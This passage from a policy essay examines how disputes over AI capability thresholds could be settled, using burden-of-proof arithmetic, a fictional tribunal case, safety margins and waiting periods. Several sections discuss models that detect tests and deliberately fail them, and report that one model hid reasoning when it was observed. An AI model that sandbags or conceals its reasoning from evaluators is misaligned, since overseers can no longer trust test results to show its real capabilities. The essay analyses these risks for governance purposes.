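| Review | Reassessment for some models, and the courts | None in the order |
| Effect | Extra legal duties | Early government access, if the developer agrees |

The European procedure is fairer to developers and easier for the public to follow. The American tests may suit the danger better, because they measure what a model can do in a particular field, whereas most European cases will probably start from training compute. Neither procedure provides for tests that the two sides design together.

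### Amodei's proposal for an agency that can block models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a much stronger American procedure. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety requirements, and could block the training or use of a model that lacked the required protection. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises his essay, reports that he suggested the AI safety body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the agency. He preferred this approach to a cap on computing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

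In June, Amodei had already called for an agency that could block or withdraw models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published then applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November proposal would let the agency act before a model presents an imminent risk, and it covers training and use inside the company.

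An agency that blocks a model as an unacceptable risk would have to follow a clear procedure, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes. Existing American law would supply part of that procedure. Courts can generally set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so the agency would need to explain its decision. It is less certain who would interpret the threshold. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, but it also recognised that Congress can give an agency the power to define a term. If Congress put "significantly helps" into a law without granting that power, a judge might have to decide what the phrase means.

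Reactions to the proposals were mixed. thezvi supported audited risk reports but asked who would audit them, who would decide whether they were good enough, and how the tests would be enforced. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He pointed out that the only federal bill it had supported, a draft from October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. A developer could therefore have conceded that its model had crossed a threshold and still argued that disaster was not imminent.

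Hot Air accused Anthropic of trying to have its own associates audit the whole industry. The accusation relies heavily on personal and financial connections and doesn't show that any auditor has given a dishonest verdict. But it is a good reason for a law to bar decision-makers with ties to any developer, including one that helped write the law.

The proposal would also have to pass Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the incoming Senate and at least 250 in the House. A bill would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives than the Democrats have. The federal procedure might not be the only one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training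 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so a model that passed the federal test could still face a dispute in California.

### An invented dispute, from complaint to precedent

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into "many well-defended systems with little human guidance". An imaginary developer, Halden, plans to release a model on 12 April 2027 and says the model is below this threshold. On 1 March a licensed testing company, Northlight, files a complaint. A three-member tribunal will decide the dispute. Halden chose one member, the regulator chose another, and those two picked the chair from a list the industry and the regulator had agreed on a year earlier.

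The regulator sends Halden a notice on 3 March that names the model version and the attacks that worry Northlight. By 8 March, Northlight's testers can use the model without its filters on an isolated network. On 15 March the two companies exchange their results. The model broke into six of 40 practice networks (15%) in Halden's tests and 14 of the same 40 (35%) in Northlight's. According to the records, the results differ because Halden stopped each attempt after eight hours, while Northlight allowed 48.

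On 17 March they agree on a joint test. A third team will build 20 new networks, and the model will have 48 hours for each. If it gets stuck, an expert may give it a single one-sentence hint, and the testers will record successes with a hint separately. Halden predicts that the model will succeed without a hint on at most three networks, and Northlight predicts at least ten. Halden promises to accept that its model has crossed the threshold if it succeeds without a hint on ten or more, and Northlight promises to withdraw if it does so on three or fewer.

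When the test ends on 27 March, the model has broken into seven networks unaided and another four after a hint, so neither promise applies. The 95% interval for the unaided success rate is still wide, from about 18% to 57%. If the true rate is 35%, Halden would concede after about 12% of identical tests and Northlight would withdraw after about 4%.

At the hearing on 31 March, nobody disputes these numbers. Halden argues that "many" means hundreds of systems and that a model that needs hints isn't working with little guidance. Northlight replies that the 11 networks included four quite different kinds of system, and that a criminal could easily come up with a one-sentence hint in two days. The tribunal's rules require a separate vote on each condition. On 5 April it rules unanimously that a single hint is little guidance, and by two votes to one that successes across four kinds of system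 are enough for "many". It adds that it would have ruled the other way on "many" if all the successes had depended on one manufacturer's software. Halden has to add the safeguards before it releases the model.

Halden appeals on 12 April because the third team had accidentally left a security program switched off on two of the networks. The appeal body excludes both networks, leaving nine successes in 18 attempts, six of them unaided. These still cover all four kinds of system, so the body upholds the ruling on 26 April. It doesn't reconsider what "many" means, because the tribunal's reading was reasonable.

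In June another developer reports that its model broke into nine of 20 networks, but an expert had worked alongside it for three hours each time. The regulator compares those three hours with the single sentence in Halden's case and closes the file within a week. Some later model will need 20 minutes of help, and a tribunal will have to decide again.

Halden and Northlight still disagree about what "many" means, but they now know that a time limit caused most of the difference between their original results. They also have a ruling 35 days after the complaint, or 56 days with the appeal.

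### Would a procedure be too slow?

In August 2026, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the idea of testing and approving models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He expected models to wait in line for their tests while China got ahead.

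Procedures in other industries can settle disputes quickly. Under a British law of 1996, either side in a dispute over a construction contract can take it to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The decision is binding unless a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement changes it, so building work can continue during any slower legal proceedings. Adjudicators sometimes make mistakes that a longer trial would avoid, but the parties can correct them later.

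A queue would also be short if only disputed models had to wait. Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold would cover about 15 new models a year. If developers' critics disputed a third of those, and each case took 35 days, one tribunal would be busy for 175 days a year. But developers tend to release models in clusters, so a second tribunal would be useful. Testers could also start before training ends, since developers often know by then that a model will be near a threshold.

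Even a fast procedure would set a developer back. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a 35-day procedure would take almost as long. Planning for a possible dispute could reduce the loss but not eliminate it. The objection is therefore strongest against a procedure that lets weak complaints stop a release. Dismissing those complaints early, perhaps within a week, would help more than shortening the tests for serious ones.

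### Who controls the evidence?

The developer has the model, the records of its training and the staff who know its weaknesses. thezvi worries that a company could write a risk report that meets the rules while revealing little, and says that even the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI haven't received the full access that employees have. If a developer withholds its worst test results, a tribunal might never learn of them.

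Penalties can discourage this. The EU can fine a general-purpose AI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it false information or refusing access to a model. It imposed a similar penalty on Facebook in 2017. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known this was possible and fined the company €110 million, but it didn't reverse its approval of the purchase. A company with a profitable AI model might find a fine of that size worth paying, so the tribunal should also be able to reopen a decision that relied on false evidence.

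Tribunals can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. If Halden had refused to hand over its test records, the tribunal could have assumed that they supported Northlight. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would make it easier to notice that evidence was missing. None of this helps if the model underperforms on purpose without its developer knowing. A second team using different methods might detect the underperformance, but the procedure can't guarantee that.

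### Could the decisions drift away from the danger?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a plan that requires companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let development continue. Dangerous models would then go ahead with "a stamp of approval". He also thinks blocking only dangerous releases would come too late, because thieves could steal a company's research before it released anything.

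Starting the procedure before training or internal use, as Amodei proposes, would partly answer the point about timing, though it wouldn't protect discoveries that a company has already made. The problem of judgement is harder to solve. A tribunal can decide fairly well whether a model broke into seven networks, but a hearing won't help if nobody can tell whether the safeguards on a much more capable model would hold. An honest tribunal would have to say that it doesn't know, and written reasons at least make it harder to present a guess as a finding. The rules would have to specify what happens in that case.

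Precedent could cause a slower kind of drift. Suppose a tribunal clears a model that breaks into 20% of the test networks. The next developer's model breaks into 22%, which is hardly different, so the tribunal clears it too. As in the sorites paradox, 20 more such steps could lead it to clear a model that breaks into more than 60%, though no single decision looked unreasonable. The tribunal can prevent this by comparing each new model with a few fixed examples instead of the last model it cleared. Its decisions could also expire after a year or two, so that old comparisons don't bind it after the technology has changed.

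A regulator can check for drift by choosing some cleared models at random each year and testing them again with the latest methods. If three out of ten turned out to have been over the threshold all along, the tribunal would know it had been too lenient or that its tests had been too weak. Retesting would give the tribunal some of the feedback that expert panels on AI lack, though it can't show whether an attack would have happened.

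## Who must prove the claim, and what applies until it is decided?

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the case. Suppose the tribunal had found it evenly balanced in the Halden case. If Northlight had to prove that the model was over the threshold, Halden could have released it without extra safeguards. If Halden had to prove that the model was below the threshold, Halden would have had to add those safeguards.

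A similar default can settle doubts about what a word means. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. A regulator that treated safety frameworks this way would probably have ruled against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, since the company wrote the framework and admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". This rule would give developers a reason to write more clearly, but also to promise less.

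### How sure is sure enough?

Where the doubt is about a fact, such as whether a fifth of novices would succeed with a model's help, the right burden depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Call the cost of a false alarm F. This is what people lose when a developer restricts a model that is really below the threshold. Call the cost of a miss M, the harm to expect when a developer fails to restrict a model that is really over it. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, then

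expected cost of restricting the model = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not restricting it = p × M

Restricting the model is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1 and M = 20), a developer should treat the model as over the threshold once the probability that it has crossed exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a miss is twice as bad, the cutoff is 1/3, or about 33%.

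Suppose two assessors both think there is a 15% chance that a model is over the threshold. One thinks missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, so she wants to restrict it. The other thinks it is only twice as bad, so he doesn't. In a meeting, the first will probably say that the model may well be dangerous, and the second that there is no good evidence of this. They sound as if they disagree about what the model can do, and their colleagues may order more tests. But any result that leaves the probability between 4.8% and 33% won't change either assessor's decision. Asking each of them for the probability and the ratio separately would show within a few minutes that they disagree only about the ratio.

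A developer and the public can differ in the same way without anyone being dishonest. The developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm, in lost sales and time, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If a miss costs society 20 times as much as a false alarm, but the developer would pay only a tenth of that, the best cutoff is 33% for the developer and 4.8% for the public. Legal liability narrows the gap. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Liability can't close the gap completely, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

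M is also hard to estimate. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study estimated that AI that matched top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. If they are right, that means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks they overestimated the increase tenfold would put the minimum at 120, and would need much stronger evidence before restricting a model.

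### Three standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be. The formula shows what each standard implies about the harm from wrong decisions. The 95% and 5% in this table are illustrative, since frameworks rarely give a number.

| Standard | Who has to prove it | Restrictions start at | What this implies about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the model has crossed | Whoever wants the restriction | 95% | A false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss |
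| More likely than not | Whoever wants the restriction | just over 50% | The two mistakes are equally bad |
| Rule-out | The developer | 5% | A miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm |

Criminal courts demand strong proof because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio corresponds to F = 10 and M = 1, which gives a cutoff of about 91%. Most civil cases use the "more likely than not" standard, since a wrong verdict about money usually hurts either side about equally.

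Neither ratio fits a model that might help someone make a weapon. If there is a 40% chance that such a model is over the threshold, and a miss does 20 units of harm for every 1 done by a false alarm, the expected harm is 8 units from leaving it unrestricted and 0.6 from restricting it. A tribunal using the civil standard would still leave it unrestricted, because a 40% chance is less than "more likely than not".

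Under the rule-out standard, Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and said it had "ruled out" that the model needed the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained a model at ASL-3. By May 2025 its policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests, so outsiders had no agreed way to check Anthropic's claim.

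OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, places the burden on developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient. But a developer that denies its model has crossed a threshold may never have to demonstrate anything unless it must also prove that the model is below that threshold.

The burden of proof can also shift during a dispute. A complainant might first have to show good reason to suspect a crossing, and only then would the developer have to rule it out. The EU's presumption about training compute works roughly like this. Shifting the burden this way spares developers from answering every rumour and leaves the harder task to the side that has the model and the test records.

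### Why ruling out is getting harder

A developer can rule out a crossing easily when its model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass. Suppose testers start with a 20% suspicion that a model is over the threshold. Their test is one that 98% of models over the threshold pass, and only 10% of models below it. If the model fails, the probability that it is over drops to

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.9) = about 0.6%

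A few generations later the test is saturated, and 95% of models below the threshold pass it too. When the next model passes, the probability that it is over the threshold rises only from 20% to (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 20.5%. That is above a cutoff of 4.8%, so the developer has to treat the model as over the threshold. Harder tests would help, but they take time to build.

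Failing a test is also less reassuring if models can detect tests. Suppose a dangerous model detects the test half the time and deliberately fails whenever it does. It will then fail 51% of the time instead of 2%, and a failure on the original, unsaturated test will lower the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 12%.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Given its test scores, Astra can't have hidden much of its hacking ability, but it is unclear how it would behave outside a test. Its clean record in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident is less reassuring if it recognised the simulation. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell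 whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under a rule-out standard for the model's behaviour, that uncertainty would have been a reason to hold it back.

### What if every new model counts as over the line?

A developer could respond to weak tests by treating all its new models as dangerous. Suppose companies release 15 frontier models in a year, two of them over the threshold, and a miss is again 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, restricting all 15 models does 13 units and restricting none does 40, so the blanket rule is better than no rule. But a test that caught both dangerous models and wrongly flagged three others would do only 3 units of harm, 10 fewer than the blanket rule, because it would leave ten safe models unrestricted.

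A blanket rule also gives developers little reason to pay for good tests, or to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, because they know the answer in advance. Customers and governments can no longer tell from the safeguards which models are worrying.

Rule-out standards also give officials a lot of power, because an official who wants to block a model only has to remain unconvinced. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that letting AI progress depend on assessed risk would be ideal if a government did it well, but that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for malice or incompetence.

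Requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions would avoid some of these losses. If adding narrow filters unnecessarily causes a loss of 1, the cutoff for adding them is 4.8%. If halting training unnecessarily causes a loss of 10, and a halt would prevent the same harm as the filters, the cutoff for a halt is 10/30, or 33%. The rules could therefore require a developer to add filters whenever it can't rule out a crossing, but to stop training only on stronger evidence.

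### Choosing a safety margin

Developers can also allow for uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the real threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "adequate margins of safety" and setting thresholds that are "good, not perfect" rather than waiting for better data. Google DeepMind's early warning levels provide such a margin.

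The size of a margin should depend on how wrong a measurement might be and how much can change before the next one. Suppose everyone agrees that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. The developer can then work down from 50%:

- The test has a standard error of 5 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%, the developer needs a result about 8 points lower (1.645 × 5).
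- Better tools and further training raise the score by up to 4 points a month, and the developer tests every three months, which takes off another 12.
- New safeguards take a month to install, which takes off 4 more.

The early-warning level is therefore 50 − 8 − 12 − 4 = 26%. If the developer tested every month, it could raise the level to 34%. Also running four times as many tasks would halve the standard error and raise the level further, to about 38%. Better testing lets a developer keep more models free of restrictions at the same risk, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for the tests.

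This calculation covers only random error and steady progress. If the testers never gave the model a tool that real attackers would use, every repetition of the test will underestimate what the model can do, and the developer needs a separate allowance for that. Sudden jumps in ability are even harder to allow for.

Developers also use up a safety margin sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's original sixfold margin was measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a developer would use up a sixfold margin in just under ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about five months.

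Whoever sets a safety margin should avoid counting the same doubt twice. If a developer sets its threshold 24 points below the dangerous level and then has to rule out even a 5% chance that its model has reached that threshold, the two requirements together may be much more cautious than anyone intended.

### Restrictions while the question is open

Even a quick procedure takes weeks, so someone has to decide what the developer may do with the model in the meantime. Without interim restrictions, the developer could release the model on the day of the complaint and make the ruling pointless. But very strict restrictions would let a competitor delay the release just by complaining.

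How strict the interim measure should be depends partly on whether the developer can undo its next step. Suppose a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm over a year, or about 0.1 over the 35 days that the Halden case took. If the developer wants to publish the model's weights, nobody can recall them later, so wrongly allowing it still does the full 20 units of harm. Waiting is then justified if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can add filters after losing the case. Only about a tenth of the year's harm would then fall within the 35 days, so the cutoff rises to 0.1/2.1, or about 4.8%. An interim ban on publishing the weights therefore needs much less evidence than a ban on all use.

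Developers have already used several milder measures. OpenAI, for example, limited access to Astra and added extra monitoring. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic's rules at the time allowed it to deliberately weaken a model or postpone its launch as a stopgap if the full safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2025, Anthropic postponed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although competitors were about to release models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

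In November 2026 Anthropic took broader steps without saying that any particular model had crossed a threshold. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that delaying the next model's training freed staff for security work, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in the company's systems. Those repairs are useful whether or not the next model turns out to be dangerous.

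### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has proposed an automatic interim measure. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", the developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study each new model before it was used to build the next.

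Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts safety and security work, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A lot of research can fit into 14 days. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

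Nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins, which avoids the hardest question. But the rule again depends on the word "significantly", and a developer could describe a major advance as a minor update. Someone also has to decide whether a new model that fixes a fault in the company's training software is doing security work or improving its successor.

Some critics think any such delay would do too much harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends on a regulator nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep others out. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the second objection, though they could still burden a newcomer that was catching up. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between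 mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause can also come too early. Researchers then spend the delay on models that aren't yet the dangerous ones and learn less about when the dangerous period will begin. He prefers slowdown measures that people can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

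The mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the delays are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. On that assumption, a 14-day delay for each generation would gain 84 days in total, and the longer proposal would gain between 360 and 540. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

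Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets smaller numbers from a model of AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A continuous policy of 14-day waits would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

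The two calculations differ partly because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Under Anthropic's rule, the previous model can keep doing research. If new models arrive every few weeks, the company never stops its research but does it with a model 14 days behind its best one. Lifland still welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones, because he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement.

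A waiting period can be useful without delaying AI by years if it is long enough to settle a dispute. A 14-day period would have ended while Halden and Northlight were still planning their joint test, but a 60-day period would have covered both the ruling and the appeal, which together took 56 days.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the waiting period runs out. If the wait ends automatically unless the agency finds a danger, the agency has the burden of proof, and a developer could gain by being slow to hand over evidence. If the wait continues until the developer shows the model is safe to use, the developer has the burden, and weak tests could extend the wait indefinitely. Anthropic has taken on the second burden for its delayed training run. It says it will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January, but it will judge for itself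 whether it has met that burden.

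## Why should the losing side accept the verdict?

If Anthropic decides in January that it is safe to start its delayed training run, people who disagree will ask why the company's judgement should settle the question. Every verdict on a threshold disappoints somebody, either a developer that has to hold back a model or critics who think a dangerous one is about to be released. The losers can sue, go to the press, lobby for a different law or look for ways around the ruling. A verdict therefore settles little unless it has legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong.

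### Representation, process and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people, in which citizens have a say, from government for the people, in which decisions solve their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added the process in between, including whether officials work openly, listen to the people affected and answer for their mistakes. A verdict on an AI model can be judged by whether those affected had representatives, whether the process was fair and open, and whether such verdicts turn out well.

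An institution can be weak on one of these and strong on another. Voters don't choose central bankers, but most people tolerate them while prices stay stable. Schmidt thought that good results could make up for limited participation, and that strong participation could make up for poor results. She thought a fair process couldn't make up for bad results, but a corrupt one could discredit good results.

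A body that judges AI models has to earn acceptance mainly through who is represented on it and how it reaches its verdicts, at least until it has a record that outsiders can check. It can't rely on its results for acceptance, as a central bank does, because it will rarely learn whether its verdicts were right.

### Four conditions for a fair decision

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. American health insurers had to decide which treatments to pay for, and patients disagreed on principle about how much money a small chance of a longer life was worth. Daniels and Sabin proposed that people could still accept such a decision as fair if the insurer published its reasons, if fair-minded people would consider those reasons relevant, if patients could appeal and the insurer revised its decisions when new evidence appeared,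 and if someone enforced these three conditions.

Many insurers refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with a bone-marrow transplant for advanced breast cancer because they considered it experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to cover the treatment for a woman who later died. Large trials reported in 1999 mostly found that the treatment didn't help patients live longer. The insurer had probably been right about the medicine, but the jury had still rejected its decision.

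OpenAI's determination on Astra did fairly well on the first two conditions, since the company published test results that were plainly relevant to hacking ability. It did worse on appeals, because only OpenAI's own board could reverse the decision. The relevance condition would also exclude some reasons that might tempt a developer, such as a rival's imminent release of a similar model. That may bear on whether to release, but it isn't evidence that a model is below a threshold.

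Critics object that somebody has to decide who counts as fair-minded. A tribunal might rule out the main argument of a person who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligent AI before it hears her case. The conditions also let people read the reasons for a decision but not take part in making it. Daniels and Sabin hoped that published reasons would inform a wider public debate, which could then change the rules. The first condition, publishing the reasons, is harder to meet in AI than in health care because the full reasons may help an attacker or a competitor.

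### Do losers accept a decision because it was fair?

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and their view of that legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. In 2002, Tyler and Yuen Huo also found that, among 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or a court, those who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision.

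Surveys like these can't fully separate cause from effect, because people angry about losing may decide afterwards that the process was unfair. A randomised trial in Queensland, which Tyler helped to write up in 2013, avoided this problem. Police set up 60 roadside checkpoints to test drivers for alcohol. At half, chosen at random, officers followed a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views. Those drivers rated the encounter as fairer and said they were more willing to cooperate. But only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and nearly all drivers pass a breath test, so few had lost anything. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers at the scripted checkpoints were less satisfied than the others.

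Fair treatment may also matter less to people with strong moral convictions. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen tracked Americans' opinions in 2000, when the government seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. People who had felt from the start that one outcome was morally required judged the fairness of the process largely by whether they got that outcome. Some critics of AI companies believe that a wrong verdict could kill everyone, so a fair hearing is unlikely to satisfy them if they lose. A company with billions of dollars at stake also differs from a driver at a checkpoint, because its lawyers will ask what defying the ruling would cost, whether or not the hearing was fair.

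### Who has the best claim to decide?

The best argument for letting the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold is that nobody else knows enough. The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. The three investigators had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. A developer's staff have months to examine a model, and they know which test results look odd.

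The developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, which is a reason to hear its evidence but doesn't by itself show that it should give the verdict. We let surgeons testify about an operation without letting them decide whether they were negligent. Outsiders who know less can also reach a sound conclusion first. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from public documents that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself and hadn't seen the confidential version of METR's report on Anthropic. Four days later, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold. Her argument may have had nothing to do with this, but the company, with better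 information, came to the same conclusion.

A fixed numerical threshold treats every developer alike, and the losing side can't complain that the judges were biased against it. If a legislature chose the number, the people affected were also represented, though only when the law was written. The losing side's best complaint is that the number doesn't measure the danger, and applying it fairly doesn't resolve that complaint. An expert panel can respond to it by examining the model itself. The panel's members can also be independent of the developer, but expertise in a subject such as virology doesn't give them the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

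A dispute procedure comes closest to what Tyler's subjects wanted, since the loser can speak, hear the other side and read the reasons. It also includes the appeal that Daniels and Sabin required. Its weak point is representation. If the developers and their regulator agree on the rules and the list of judges, the people who would suffer most from an attack have had no say in either.

This leads some people to think that only elected bodies may decide how much risk is acceptable. Whether a more useful model is worth a slightly higher chance of an epidemic is a question of values, and voters can remove a politician who decides it badly. Newman and colleagues do not go this far, since they want academics and civil society groups to share the decision with governments.

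Elected bodies usually delegate the details to agencies. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. An AI agency could publish a similar goal for each kind of catastrophe and let a panel or tribunal decide whether a model's risk exceeds it. That risk would be much harder to estimate than a reactor's, but the losing side could at least see whether it had lost on the facts or on how much risk officials would accept.

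### What experts said in the Oxford survey

Schuett and colleagues, from Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, asked experts who should set thresholds and who should check them. Of the 379 people they invited in autumn 2024, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part could skip any question. Scores again run from −2 to 2, where 2 means strong agreement.

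| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies should set them for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
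| State actors should verify this | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify this | 0.79 |

Respondents were thus much happier to let companies check their own models than to let them choose the standard. A person could agree that all three groups should do the checking, so these weren't rival options. Of all 98 statements, respondents agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next that conflicts of interest could influence how people set them (1.54). Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that a company should tell an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33).

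The respondents also wanted input from research institutions (1.43) more than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). About a quarter of those who gave their sector were academics, so some were recommending people like themselves. Some worried that the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a stronger objection to asking them what a model can do than to asking them what risk is acceptable.

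The OECD also ran a public consultation alongside the survey, with six open questions on its website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could respond, but only 45 people did, at least three of whom also took the survey. Twelve stressed the need for expert assessment and eight wanted public consultation. The organisers publicised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, so the respondents were hardly a cross-section of the public. Neither the survey nor the consultation shows what people outside the field would accept.

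### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them?

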